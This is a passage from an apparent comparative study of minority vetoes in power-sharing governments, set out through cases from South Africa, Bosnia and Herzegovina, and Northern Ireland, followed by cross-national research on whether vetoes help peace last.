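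Sufficient consensus requires 60 per cent of the seats, or 240. MDWiki's *2024 South African government formation* records that the coalition grew to 288 seats. The ANC and the DA together have 246, but all the partners without the DA have only 201. On paper, then, the DA has the veto in government that de Klerk failed to get. It can also block changes to the rule, because *Foundational Principles of the GNU* (2024) sets out that amending the agreement requires sufficient consensus too.

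But 201 seats is also a bare majority of the National Assembly, and the coalition agreement does not bind parliament. In April 2025 the ANC passed a budget framework that included a rise in value-added tax by 194 votes to 182. The DA voted against it, and some parties outside the coalition voted for it. The DA went to court, and within weeks the finance minister withdrew the tax rise, partly because he could not be sure of the votes to finish passing the budget. The DA's power came more from litigation and the ANC's shortage of seats than from the 60% rule.

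The DA has also used its ministries. Dean Macpherson, the DA minister whose department would have to carry out the Expropriation Act, filed no legal argument defending it and told the court he would accept its ruling. SABC News' *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in expropriation case* (2026) reports that the judges asked whether his decision was legal or political.

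## Bosnia: entity voting, vital interests and an outside enforcer

The constitution that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 gives vetoes to the country's three main peoples and its two territories, with no end date. The settlement also created a foreign overseer, the High Representative, who since 1997 has been able to impose laws that those vetoes would otherwise block.

Bosnia and Herzegovina left Yugoslavia in 1992, and about 100,000 people died in the war that followed. Bosnian Serb leaders fought to avoid living as a minority in the new state. In the 2013 census, about 50% of the population were Bosniaks, who are mostly Muslim, 31% were Serbs and 15% were Croats. The presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia reached a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio. Under it, the Serbs gave up secession but kept their own territory, Republika Srpska, with 49% of the land. Bosniaks and Croats shared most of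 the rest as the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina. These two "entities" run most public services, and the central state has few powers.

The negotiators added special powers for the three peoples late and reluctantly, according to Németh and Hispán (2025) in *The functioning of democratic institutions in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, a report for the Council of Europe. The outline principles for the talks had not included these powers.

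### Vetoes by office, territory and people

Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat to the three-member presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. The presidency runs foreign policy and proposes the state budget. Two members can take a decision if all three cannot agree, but the third has three days to declare it destructive of a vital interest of the entity that elected them. A Serb member's declaration goes to the assembly of Republika Srpska, and a Bosniak or Croat member's goes to the delegates of the same people in the Federation's upper house. The decision lapses if two thirds of the assembly or of those delegates confirm the declaration within ten days. A member therefore cannot block a decision alone, whereas Küçük could in Cyprus.

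Both chambers of parliament must approve a law. The House of Representatives has 42 members, 28 from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has 15 delegates, five from each people.

Entity voting applies in both chambers. A bill needs an ordinary majority, which should include at least a third of the members from each entity. If the majority does not, the chair and two deputies have three days to find the missing support. If they fail, the bill still passes by ordinary majority unless at least two thirds of either entity's members voted against it.

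Delegates invoke the vital-interest procedure on behalf of a people instead of a territory, and only in the House of Peoples. Three of a people's five delegates can declare that a bill would destroy a vital interest of their people. The bill then needs a majority among the delegates of each people. If most of another people's delegates dispute the claim, a commission of three has five days to settle the matter. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court. The constitution does not define a vital interest and provides only for the court to check that the procedure was followed correctly. In 2004, however, the court began to judge the claims themselves, agreeing with Croat delegates that a higher education bill did not protect teaching in their language. In 2005 it rejected a Croat objection to a broadcasting law.

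### One bill through parliament

Suppose ministers propose a single national agency to pay farm subsidies. In the House of Representatives, 26 members from the Federation and four from Republika Srpska vote for the bill, and the other 12 members vote against it. The bill has a majority, but it also needs votes from at least a third of the 14 members from Republika Srpska, which means five. The chair and deputies try to win over another member. If no one changes their vote, the bill fails because ten of the 14 members from Republika Srpska, more than two thirds, voted against it.

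A single member can change the result. If one of the ten had voted in favour, the bill would have passed at once. If that member had abstained, the bill would still have lacked the support of a third but would have passed at the second step, with only nine votes against.

The bill then goes to the House of Peoples, which cannot meet unless at least three delegates from each people attend, so three Serbs can stop the bill by staying away. If they attend, they can vote against it or claim that it harms a vital interest.

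| Stage | Who can stop the bill | Do they need to give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives, entity voting | 10 of 14 members from Republika Srpska, or 19 of 28 from the Federation | No |
| House of Peoples, quorum | 3 of the 5 delegates of any people | No |
| House of Peoples, entity voting | 4 of the 5 delegates from Republika Srpska, or 7 of 10 from the Federation | No |
| House of Peoples, vital interest | 3 of the 5 delegates of any people | Yes, and the Constitutional Court can reject it |

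The presidency does not sign laws and has no veto over a bill like this one.

### Why parties rarely claim a vital interest

The Bosnian constitutional lawyer Kasim Trnka and colleagues studied parliament's decisions from 1996 to 2007. By the figures usually cited from their work, parliament failed to pass about 260 of some 530 bills, roughly 150 of them because of entity voting. In *Of veto players and entity-voting*, Bahtić-Kunrath (2011) analysed the bills that parliament adopted and rejected between 2006 and 2010, and found that bills the European Union wanted as part of its partnership with Bosnia faced severe obstacles. Members from both entities used entity voting to press ethnic interests instead of compromising. Bahtić-Kunrath considers the rule an important reason why Bosnian politics favours the status quo. Delegates have claimed a vital interest far less often than members have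 used entity voting.

The obvious reason is that entity voting requires no justification and blocks a bill outright. Delegates who claim a vital interest must say what it is, and they may lose in court. Some scholars therefore propose making parties justify every veto.

This difference probably exaggerates how much having to give a reason deters members from using a veto. Members from Republika Srpska who can defeat a bill in the House of Representatives never have to consider whether it threatens a vital Serb interest. Croats do not have this option, because they hold too few of the Federation's 28 seats to reach the 19 votes needed to block a bill. They depend instead on the House of Peoples, where they have as many delegates as the Bosniaks. Németh and Hispán therefore describe the entity veto as relevant mainly to Republika Srpska.

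Boycotts have since become the more important obstacle. The largest Serb party, the SNSD, and the largest Croat party, the HDZ, each had three delegates in the House of Peoples in 2025, so either could deny it a quorum. When Németh and Hispán visited Sarajevo that November, the House postponed a session because three Croat delegates were absent. According to the Office of the High Representative's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), every law the House of Representatives had recently passed was waiting in the House of Peoples. Those bills had survived entity voting, so their opponents evidently lacked the ten votes needed to block them in the House of Representatives and used the quorum rule instead.

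Blocking the state budget also causes little immediate disruption, because last year's budget stays in force provisionally if parliament does not pass a new one. This keeps offices open and avoids the gap that expired tax laws left in Cyprus, but the offices' funding loses value over time. State institutions ran on temporary financing throughout 2025 and again from January 2026. The OHR reports that their budget has stayed at about the same level for more than a decade, despite inflation and new duties, while the entities' budgets have grown. This suits parties that want a weak central state, because they can weaken it without repealing any laws.

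### How the High Representative bypasses a veto

Annex 10 of the Dayton agreement created the High Representative to oversee the agreement's civilian side. The Peace Implementation Council, an informal group of states and organisations that support the settlement, chooses who holds the office. At a meeting in Bonn in December 1997, the council endorsed a much stronger interpretation of the role. The resulting "Bonn powers" let the High Representative impose laws and remove public officials (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026).

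High Representatives first settled questions on which the parties had deadlocked, such as citizenship, the flag and car number plates. Later they imposed laws creating a state border service and a state court. They usually declared that a law would apply until parliament adopted the same text without changes. Parliament's vetoes then protected the law, because repealing it required the consent of both entities. Bosniak and Croat members could therefore block the repeal of a law that Serb members could have stopped as a bill.

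Removing officials was a more direct method. In 2001 the High Representative dismissed Ante Jelavić, the Croat member of the presidency, for backing a separate Croat administration. In June 2004 a later High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb politicians and officials in one day over the failure to arrest war crimes suspects.

In a much smaller recent case, the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, ordered money for new voting technology in July 2025. The state finance minister, from the SNSD, did not release it. In February 2026 Schmidt issued an interpretation of the order that let the deputy minister sign instead. Voters used electronic identification and ballot scanners across the country that October, according to Slobodna Bosna's *OGLASIO SE OHR* (2026).

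### Did the outsider replace compromise?

In 2005 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, gave the High Representative much of the credit for keeping the state working. It called the power to impose laws a "safety valve", because parliament's rules offered too many chances to block urgent legislation. But it thought a foreign official could not keep passing laws in a democracy, and it advised giving up the power gradually as Bosnia reformed those rules.

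Critics say the High Representative's power to impose laws removed the need for reform. A Serb or Bosniak leader could refuse a compromise, take credit with voters for standing firm, and leave the High Representative to pass the law, so neither side had to show that it could accept a deal.

Events after 2006 offer a rough test of whether the High Representative's powers were the main obstacle to agreement. Christian Schwarz-Schilling took the office that year and announced that he would step back, and his successors used the powers less for much of the next fifteen years. The gridlock that Bahtić-Kunrath found nevertheless dates from the first years of this period. In April 2006 a set of constitutional amendments also failed by two votes in the House of Representatives. The Bosniak leader Haris Silajdžić opposed them because they left entity voting in place, according to Forum of Federations'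 *Bosnia and Herzegovina*.

The test is imperfect because the office stayed open, and each side could still hope that a High Representative would one day impose what it wanted. Milorad Dodik, who became prime minister of Republika Srpska in 2006, also took a harder line than the previous government. Still, these years suggest that withdrawing an enforcer does not by itself produce compromise where the vetoes remain and one side prefers a weak state.

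Bosnian Serb leaders object that the veto they accepted at Dayton gives them little protection if a foreigner can override it. They say the central state has taken powers that the entities held in 1995, and they now call for a return to the "original Dayton". This is a version of the commitment problem. A guarantor strong enough to make the majority keep its promises can also change the bargain, and the weaker party has no veto over the guarantor. No High Representative has abolished entity voting, however, and the Serb leaders' case is weaker for some of the largest transfers, such as the single army and value-added tax, because Serb members of parliament voted for them, though under heavy foreign pressure.

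### People who belong to none of the three peoples

The constitution classes everyone who is not a Bosniak, Croat or Serb as "Others". They include Roma, Jews, people from mixed families and people who decline an ethnic label. They numbered roughly 130,000 in the 2013 census. They can vote and sit in the House of Representatives, but they cannot stand for the presidency or join the House of Peoples.

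Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this at the European Court of Human Rights. The government argued that the rules had been necessary for peace. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) the court accepted that they had helped to end a brutal war, but found that 14 years later no reasonable justification remained for excluding the two men completely, and held that both bans were discriminatory. Later cases extended the ruling to others, including Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak who could not stand for the presidency because he lived in Republika Srpska, where the seat belongs to a Serb.

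Slaven Kovačević, a Sarajevo resident who identifies with none of the three peoples, complained that as a voter he could choose only between Bosniak and Croat candidates for the presidency and had no say in the Serb seat. A chamber of the court found in his favour in 2023. In June 2025 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, reversed that ruling and declared his application inadmissible. As Németh and Hispán explain the reasoning, a state may limit the right to vote in ways it may not limit the right to stand for office, and it may draw electoral districts to follow its constitutional structure. They expect this to help in finding a reform, presumably because Bosnia could open the offices to everyone and still elect them separately in each entity.

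The Grand Chamber left the 2009 judgment in place, but Bosnia has still not carried it out. An amendment needs approval from both chambers, including two thirds of the votes in the House of Representatives, and the usual vetoes apply. Each group that benefits from the current rules can therefore block a reform it dislikes, while the people the rules exclude have no veto to bargain with. In October 2026 Bosnia held its fifth general election under the discriminatory rules since the judgment.

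### Dodik's conviction and the repealed laws

The crisis that led to Dodik's removal began with a dispute over public property. In February 2022 the assembly of Republika Srpska passed a law claiming buildings and land that belonged to the state. Schmidt suspended the law in April, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in September. The assembly responded in June 2023 by declaring that the court's decisions did not bind Republika Srpska. Schmidt annulled that law and made it a crime to defy the High Representative's decisions. Dodik, by then president of Republika Srpska, signed the annulled legislation anyway.

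In February 2025 the state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison, which it later converted to a fine, and banned him from public office for six years. The assembly retaliated with laws against the state's courts and police in Republika Srpska. After his appeal failed, the election commission ended his mandate on 6 August. At first the assembly rejected the decision, told officials not to help organise an early election and planned a referendum.

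The SNSD changed course within about two months. On 29 September it agreed to contest the election, and on 18 October the assembly appointed an acting president and repealed the laws that the Constitutional Court had found unconstitutional. The United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik and his associates at the same time.

Two other pressures came from inside Republika Srpska. The main Serb opposition party had decided to stand, so a boycott would have given it the presidency. Serb officials had also ignored Dodik. When the assembly threatened to prosecute those who stayed in state institutions, only three left, according to Németh and Hispán. A court order works only if people follow it, and many of those who did so here were Serbs, even though their leader was defying the court. The sanctions deal may have mattered as much, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

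Siniša Karan of the SNSD won the November election with 50.4% of the vote to his opponent's 48.2%. The election commission found widespread fraud and ordered a new vote at 136 polling stations, and Karan won narrowly again in February 2026. Dodik remained party leader, and by April, according to the OHR, he was again describing Republika Srpska as a step towards union with Serbia.

### Divided guarantors and the election of 2026

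Schmidt announced his departure on 11 May 2026. The OHR's statement, *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), called it a personal decision, while Tageblatt's *US-Diplomat soll in Bosnien Machtvakuum verhindern* (2026) attributes it to American pressure. The council's steering board met in June but failed to choose a successor. Rathfelder's *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt* (2026) reports that France, Germany and Britain had rejected the American favourite and that Washington threatened consequences. The American diplomat Louis Crishock took over as acting High Representative on 1 July.

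In Cyprus the guarantors split along the same lines as the rival communities, but in Bosnia the split is between allies who have supported the High Representative's office for three decades. This division gives Dodik's party more reason to wait, because an enforcer without united backing is easier to ignore.

Crishock, although American, was no gentler than Schmidt in his first report to the UN. He warned that boycotts of parliament and attempts to build separate institutions in Republika Srpska could lead to de facto separation, according to Federalna's *OHR upozorava na slabljenje državnih institucija BiH* (2026). Dodik replied that the report proved the office should close (Federalna, *Uoči sjednice Vijeća sigurnosti UN-a*, 2026).

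The government of Republika Srpska also complained to the UN that the Constitutional Court had only seven of its nine judges, in breach of the constitution. Federalna's *Lobiranje nije promijenilo izvještaj OHR-a* (2026) points out that Republika Srpska's own authorities refuse to appoint the missing two. Five judges make a quorum, so the court can still sit, whereas Cyprus's constitutional court stopped when its neutral president left. But Serbs can more easily reject the Bosnian court's rulings while the seats their own assembly should fill are empty.

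*Bosnia Votes* (The Levant Files, 2026) reports that early results from the 4 October election put the Bosniak Denis Bećirović and the Serb Željka Cvijanović on course to keep their seats in the presidency. Darijana Filipović of the HDZ took the Croat seat from Željko Komšić, who had won it four times with heavy support from Bosniak areas. Voters in the Federation may vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member, so Bosniaks, who far outnumber Croats, can decide who holds the Croat seat. Muslim voters once decided many of Lebanon's Christian seats in a similar way. The HDZ had long complained that the Croats' veto in the presidency was held by someone most Croats had not chosen.

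Dodik's party, the SNSD, won clearly in Republika Srpska, as Oslobođenje's *Izbori u Bosni i Hercegovini* (2026) reports. The entity's assembly chooses the five Serb delegates to the House of Peoples, so the SNSD will probably keep the three it needs to prevent a quorum. On 2 December Crishock, still only acting High Representative, urged the parties to form governments quickly at every level, according to Sarajevo Times' *Crishock after the PIC Session* (2026).

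## Northern Ireland: cross-community consent and repeated suspension

The 1998 settlement gave each of Northern Ireland's two main communities a veto over contested laws and a share in the joint office that heads the government. Either side can bring the government down by leaving that office. Northern Ireland has had no working government for almost ten of the 27 years since the new institutions opened.

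Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want to stay in the United Kingdom. Nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want to join the Republic of Ireland. The border of 1921 gave unionists a secure majority, and one unionist party then governed from Stormont for half a century. Historians usually credit nationalists with passing a single bill in that time, a law to protect wild birds. The British government closed the Stormont parliament in 1972, during a conflict that eventually killed about 3,500 people. Nationalists would not accept a new parliament in which a unionist majority could govern alone again, and the Belfast Agreement of April 1998 ruled that out.

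### The two tests of cross-community support

Each member of the Northern Ireland Assembly registers as a unionist, a nationalist or "other". Some decisions, such as electing the Speaker, always need cross-community support, and members can demand it for most other votes. Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998* (1998), a proposal has this support if it passes either of two tests:

- a majority of all members voting, a majority of the unionists voting and a majority of the nationalists voting are in favour;
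- 60% of all members voting, 40% of the unionists voting and 40% of the nationalists voting are in favour.

The Assembly has 90 seats. The 2022 election produced 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. Suppose all 90 vote on a bill that needs cross-community support.

| | For | Against | Needed under the first test | Needed under the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unionists | 15 | 22 | 19 | 15 |
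| Nationalists | 30 | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| Others | 12 | 6 | – | – |
| All members | 57 | 33 | 46 | 54 |

The bill is four unionist votes short under the first test but passes because it meets the second. If one of the 15 unionists voted against it instead, it would fail both tests despite 56 votes in favour. Three of the "others" could do the same without changing the result. The Alliance Party, which holds most of those seats, complains for this reason that its votes count for less.

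The largest party on each side can defeat such a bill alone. In 2022 the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) won 25 seats, leaving 12 other unionists, and Sinn Féin won 27, leaving eight other nationalists. But a party must vote to block a bill, because both tests count only the members who vote. If the DUP stayed away, the votes of seven of the other 12 unionists would satisfy the unionist part of the first test. In Belgium and Bosnia, though, a group can block a bill by walking out.

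At first, members could change their designation quite freely. In November 2001 three Alliance members redesignated as unionists for a few days so that David Trimble, the leader of the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), could win re-election as First Minister. The law now lets members change designation only if they join or leave a party.

Assembly members can use a petition of concern to require cross-community support for an ordinary bill or motion. In its original form, the *Northern Ireland Act 1998* let any 30 members do this by signing a petition. The bill can still pass, but an ordinary majority is no longer enough.

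### Stopping the government by leaving it

The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers despite their titles. Neither can take the office's decisions without the other, and if one resigns, the other loses the post too. Unlike a petition, which affects one vote and leaves ministers at work, a resignation can stop the whole government, including business that nobody objects to. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) counts three long breaks in government caused this way, and there was a shorter one in 2000.

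| Without a working government | What caused it | What helped to end it |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2000 | Trimble was about to resign because the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had not begun to disarm | An IRA promise to put its weapons beyond use |
| October 2002 to May 2007 | Unionists threatened to leave after police searched Sinn Féin's offices over an alleged IRA spy ring | IRA disarmament in 2005 and the St Andrews Agreement of 2006 |
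| January 2017 to January 2020 | Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness resigned over the DUP's handling of a failed energy subsidy | The New Decade, New Approach agreement |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | The DUP's Paul Givan resigned over trade rules that followed Brexit | Changes to those rules and further promises from London |

In 2000 and 2002 the British government formally suspended the Assembly, partly to avoid a resignation that would have forced an election, and its own ministers ran Northern Ireland. After the St Andrews Agreement it no longer had the power to suspend the Assembly. In the two later breaks, civil servants ran the departments most of the time, with limited authority to take new decisions.

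The St Andrews Agreement also changed how the First Minister and deputy First Minister take office. Until then they stood as a pair and needed the votes of a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. By 2006 the largest parties were the DUP and Sinn Féin, and DUP members would not vote for a Sinn Féin leader. Under the new rules, broadly, the largest party nominates the First Minister, and the largest party on the other side nominates the deputy. This allowed the DUP and Sinn Féin to govern together from May 2007. But if either party refused to nominate anyone, no other party could fill the post.

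The St Andrews changes added vetoes inside the Executive, Northern Ireland's cabinet. Ministers must bring significant or controversial decisions to the Executive, where any three of them can require a cross-community vote.

Parties leave office partly because the British government will offer concessions to get ministers back to work, whereas a petition can only block a proposal. Sinn Féin obtained a promise of legislation for the Irish language in 2020, and the DUP obtained looser checks on goods from Great Britain and a new procedure for resisting EU rules. The parties may also lose little by staying out. According to the Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland’s “government in name only” is failing to deliver*, the dominant parties do not seem to suffer for poor results.

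The side that wants to keep existing law can lose its veto when the Assembly stops working. For years the DUP used petitions of concern to block same-sex marriage. In 2019, while Sinn Féin's walkout kept the Assembly closed, the UK Parliament legislated for same-sex marriage and decriminalised abortion. In 2022, during a DUP boycott, Parliament passed the Irish language law that many unionists had resisted.

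### The 159 petitions of 1998 to 2017

Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017, according to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*. It lists ten subjects that account for 75 of the petitions, and groups the subjects by whether the signatories seem to have been protecting a vital interest of their community.

| Probably a communal interest | Petitions | Probably something else | Petitions |
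|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 13 | Welfare reform | 19 |
| Local government reform | 10 | Planning reform | 7 |
| Irish language | 9 | Same-sex marriage | 5 |
| Flags | 4 | Travellers' rights | 4 |
| Bill of Rights | 2 | Abortion | 2 |

A petition's subject is only a rough guide to its motive. A party can have ordinary partisan reasons for blocking a justice bill, and a benefit cut may hurt one community more than the other. The abortion petitions are a clearer case, because the DUP's position had support among conservative Catholics as well as Protestants.

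Most petitions came from the 2011–2016 term. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* finds that DUP members signed 86 of that term's 115 petitions, all but four of them without another party. Sinn Féin members signed 29, as did members of the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), the smaller nationalist party. The DUP had 38 of the 108 seats at the time and was the only party that could reach 30 signatures alone.

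There were fewer separate disputes than the total of 115 petitions suggests. The petitions concerned only 31 bills and motions, since members often petitioned against many amendments to one bill. The Detail reports that the DUP petitioned against 47 amendments to a welfare bill. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other count of only 19 petitions on welfare over the whole period.

Some petitions of concern had nothing to do with protecting a community. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition defeated the motion. Petitions also blocked the punishment of three members for misconduct.

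The petition of concern did not stop the Assembly from legislating. Alex Schwartz, a lawyer at Queen's University Belfast, found that the Assembly passed 86 laws between 2007 and 2014, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. He objected to how members used the petition rather than how often.

### The reforms of 2020 and 2022

In 2015 the DUP and Sinn Féin promised to use petitions only in exceptional circumstances and to explain the harm they feared. They were supposed to send the new guidelines to the Speaker within a month, but had not done so ten months later.

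All the main parties made a similar promise in the New Decade, New Approach agreement of January 2020. Petitions would be a last resort, each would come with a statement of its grounds, and members would have 14 days to consider it. The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* (2022) then rewrote the legal rule:

- 30 members must sign the petition, and 30 must confirm it after the 14 days;
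- they must include members of at least two parties, a party member and an independent, or two independents;
- they cannot use a petition to block a sanction against a member or the first vote on a bill's general principles.

The Assembly shrank from 108 seats to 90 in 2017, but a petition of concern still needed 30 signatures. No party has won 30 seats since, so the DUP would have needed signatures from outside the party even without the 2022 Act. The Act's two-party rule will matter only if one party has 30 seats again, and even then a single independent's signature would satisfy it.

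The section of the Act that governs petitions does not mention reasons. It leaves procedure to the Assembly's rules and gives nobody the power to reject a petition because its grounds are weak.

### The Irish-medium education bill

Members submitted no petitions from January 2020 to January 2022. The DUP then walked out, which made the question irrelevant for two years. A dispute in November 2026 properly tested the reforms. Pat Sheehan of Sinn Féin had introduced a bill requiring the education department to plan for enough staff in schools that teach in Irish. The DUP tabled a petition against the bill, which the UUP signed and a smaller unionist party, Traditional Unionist Voice (TUV), supported, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026).

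Members debated the bill past midnight but could not vote until the waiting period ended. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that the bill fell on 24 November, when 43 of the 73 members present supported it. If all 73 voted, it was one vote short of 60%. One more vote would not have been enough, because the unionist parties opposed the bill and it had no realistic chance of winning the support of 40% of unionists.

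The DUP's leader, Gavin Robinson, linked the petition to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in a dispute over parades at Drumcree, in Portadown. Paul Givan, now the education minister, said on television that he did not want a two-tier system that favoured Irish, and that his party would not let Sinn Féin have the legislation because of its recent conduct (Tuairisc.ie's *Is teanga ghalánta í agus is maith liom daoine a chluistin ag*). The UUP's leader, Jon Burrows, objected instead that the bill was expensive and duplicated work the department was already doing.

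The petition's designers had subjects like language in mind. But a staffing plan for Irish-medium schools would not obviously have threatened a vital interest of unionists, and Sinn Féin's conduct in another dispute was no reason to think that it would. Sheehan called the petition an abuse of a protection for minorities. David Brooks of the DUP replied that it was lawful and that nobody was being punished. Brooks was right about the law, and the reform is weak because it allows such petitions. The DUP easily found a second party, and nobody changed their mind during the 14 days. In Belgium, by contrast, a suspended bill goes to a cabinet in which both language groups must agree.

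The threshold may still deter some petitions. On the night of that debate the Assembly passed another Sinn Féin bill, on payments to poorer families during school holidays, by an ordinary majority of 49 votes to 24. Givan had called the bill "fiscally reckless". Its 24 opponents were fewer than the 30 members needed for a petition, although some members were absent.

### The Stormont Brake

Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods, so that trade can cross the Irish border without checks. The Stormont Brake, which Britain and the EU agreed in 2023 during the DUP's boycott, lets 30 Assembly members from at least two parties ask the British government to stop a new or amended EU rule from applying. The government must refuse unless the rule would have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland. It refused the first request, over chemical labelling, in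 January 2025.

In November 2026, 34 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly tried to use the Stormont Brake to stop a reform of EU customs law. Sir Chris Bryant, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, turned them down on 18 November, although he accepted that the DUP, UUP, TUV and independent signatories had met every procedural condition, including the requirement that the request be a last resort (Bryant, 2026, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland regarding Stormont Brake*). He told parliament that the reform would simplify paperwork for traders, and that more than 99% of parcels sent to Northern Ireland would avoid a new EU handling fee (Bryant, 2026, *Stormont Brake*).

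The petition and the Brake need the same number of signatures, and much the same parties used both within a few days. Only the petition worked, because it takes effect automatically. The Brake required a minister to agree that the harm was serious enough, and that minister also had relations with the EU to protect.

Bryant argues that the Brake is useful even when nobody uses it, because the possibility of its use encourages Britain and the EU to soften their rules in advance. The exemption for parcels is some evidence for this, but both sides had other reasons to avoid a fee on nearly every parcel. The threat is also probably less credible after two refusals.

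### How the rules came to protect unionists

Nationalists were the obvious beneficiaries in 1998, when unionists could still have passed any ordinary bill by voting together.

| Election | Seats | Unionist | Nationalist | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 108 | 58 | 42 | 8 |
| 2017 | 90 | 40 | 39 | 11 |
| 2022 | 90 | 37 | 35 | 18 |

Unionists lost their Assembly majority in 2017. Sinn Féin became the largest party in 2022, and its Assembly leader, Michelle O'Neill, became First Minister when the government returned in 2024. Nationalists have no majority either, but with Alliance's votes they can outvote unionists, as they did on the Irish-medium bill. Emerson (2026) wrote *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* in June, after three unionist parties had blocked a plan to raise the age of criminal responsibility.

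Unlike South Africa's white minority, which negotiated its guarantees just before it lost power, Northern Ireland's unionists acquired theirs largely by accident, through a rule meant to restrain them. A majority that sees no need for a mutual veto therefore still has a good reason to accept one, because it may need the protection later.

The cross-community consent rule does not cover the question unionists care about most, which is whether Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom. Under the 1998 Act, a simple majority in a referendum can take it out, and unionists as a group cannot veto the result. A poll in November 2026 found 46% for staying and 42% for a united Ireland, compared with a ten-point gap in 2024. The UK Parliament can also change the rule by ordinary majority. It did so for the vote on whether to keep the post-Brexit trade rules, which the Assembly approved in December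 2024 by 48 votes to 36 without unionist support.

### Plans to end the power of collapse

In the autumn of 2026 the DUP used its petition but stayed in office. As the dispute over Drumcree grew, some members wanted the deputy First Minister, Emma Little-Pengelly, to resign in order to remove O'Neill from office. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 31/10/26* (2026) reports that Robinson refused and that the party instead barred O'Neill from an economic summit with the prime minister. A poll reported in Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 21/11/26* (2026) found that 49% of unionists supported a resignation and 43% opposed it.

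That November, the SDLP published a plan to take this option away. If a party refused to nominate a First Minister or deputy First Minister, the post would pass to the next eligible party. 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026) reports that the party also wants to call both leaders Joint First Ministers, change how the Assembly elects its Speaker and remove the extra vetoes that St Andrews created in the Executive. In the longer term it would consider voluntary coalitions and less reliance on designation. The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, planned in September to ask his British counterpart, Andy Burnham, to consider ending the veto that lets a party stop the Assembly or the Executive from functioning (The Irish Times' *Martin to raise North parties’ blocking veto at Burnham meeting* (2026)).

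Sinn Féin has said it is open to reform. Under the SDLP's proposed rule, it would give up as much as the DUP would, since either party can now shut down the government alone.

Unionists often object that demands for reform grew louder once they needed the protection, even though Sinn Féin had earlier kept the government closed for three years. *Reform of a constitutional fundamental* makes the related argument that greatly weakening the requirement for consent from both communities would go against constitutional principle and misread political reality. It also criticises the British government for having already changed the rules without support from both sides.

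The SDLP's immediate proposals would leave the petition in place, so unionists could still block laws in the Assembly. The harder objection is that unionists would lose leverage over decisions made outside it. The trade rules that led the DUP to leave office in 2022 came from an agreement between London and Brussels, which a petition could not have blocked. Leaving was the DUP's strongest form of pressure, and one of the concessions it won, the Brake, has failed both times it was tried. A party that gave up the power to leave would reasonably want something better than the Brake in return.

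Passing the post to another party might not end a boycott either. If the rule kept the post within the same community, in 2022 it would have gone to the UUP, which had nine seats. Unionist voters would have put heavy pressure on the UUP's leaders to refuse as well. If they had accepted, most unionist members would have been in opposition to the person holding the unionist post.

A government can stay in office and still fail to make decisions. The Executive has not agreed a budget for the current financial year, and departments can spend only up to 95% of last year's funding. London has offered about £1.5 billion over three years, which Northern Irish ministers say is too little. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 05/12/26* (2026) reports that O'Neill and Little-Pengelly met Burnham in Glasgow on 3 December without announcing a deal. Bryant has warned that in January departments will run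 out of legal authority to spend, and his officials are considering setting the budget themselves through legislation in London.

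## What studies across many countries find about vetoes and entrenchment

Six countries are not enough to show how often vetoes succeed, partly because scholars tend to write about places where something went badly wrong. Statistical studies compare dozens of settlements or democracies, but most measure power-sharing as a package in which minority vetoes are one of several parts, so there is little evidence on vetoes alone.

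### Power-sharing and the return of war

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished political, territorial, military and economic power-sharing, and used survival analysis to estimate what made peace last longer. The more of these kinds an agreement specified, the more likely peace was to endure.

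Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) point out in *Safeguarding Democracy* that all but one of the 38 settlements contained some power-sharing. The study of these settlements therefore compares those that had a lot of it with those that had a little, and shows almost nothing about the effect of having none. Enemies who agree on cabinet seats, regional autonomy, army posts and money may also distrust each other less to begin with, so their peace might have lasted longer whatever the terms.

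### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing countries with and without guarantees creates a bias in the other direction. Parties insist on guarantees where they fear each other most, which is where war is most likely anyway.

Suppose there are 100 settlements, half in dangerous countries and half in calmer ones. A veto lowers the chance of failure by 10 percentage points everywhere, from 60% to 50% in the dangerous countries and from 20% to 10% in the calmer ones. Negotiators adopt vetoes in 40 of the settlements in dangerous countries but only 10 of those in calmer ones.

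| | With a veto | Failures | Without a veto | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous countries | 40 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Calmer countries | 10 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that vetoes raise the risk of failure by 14 points.

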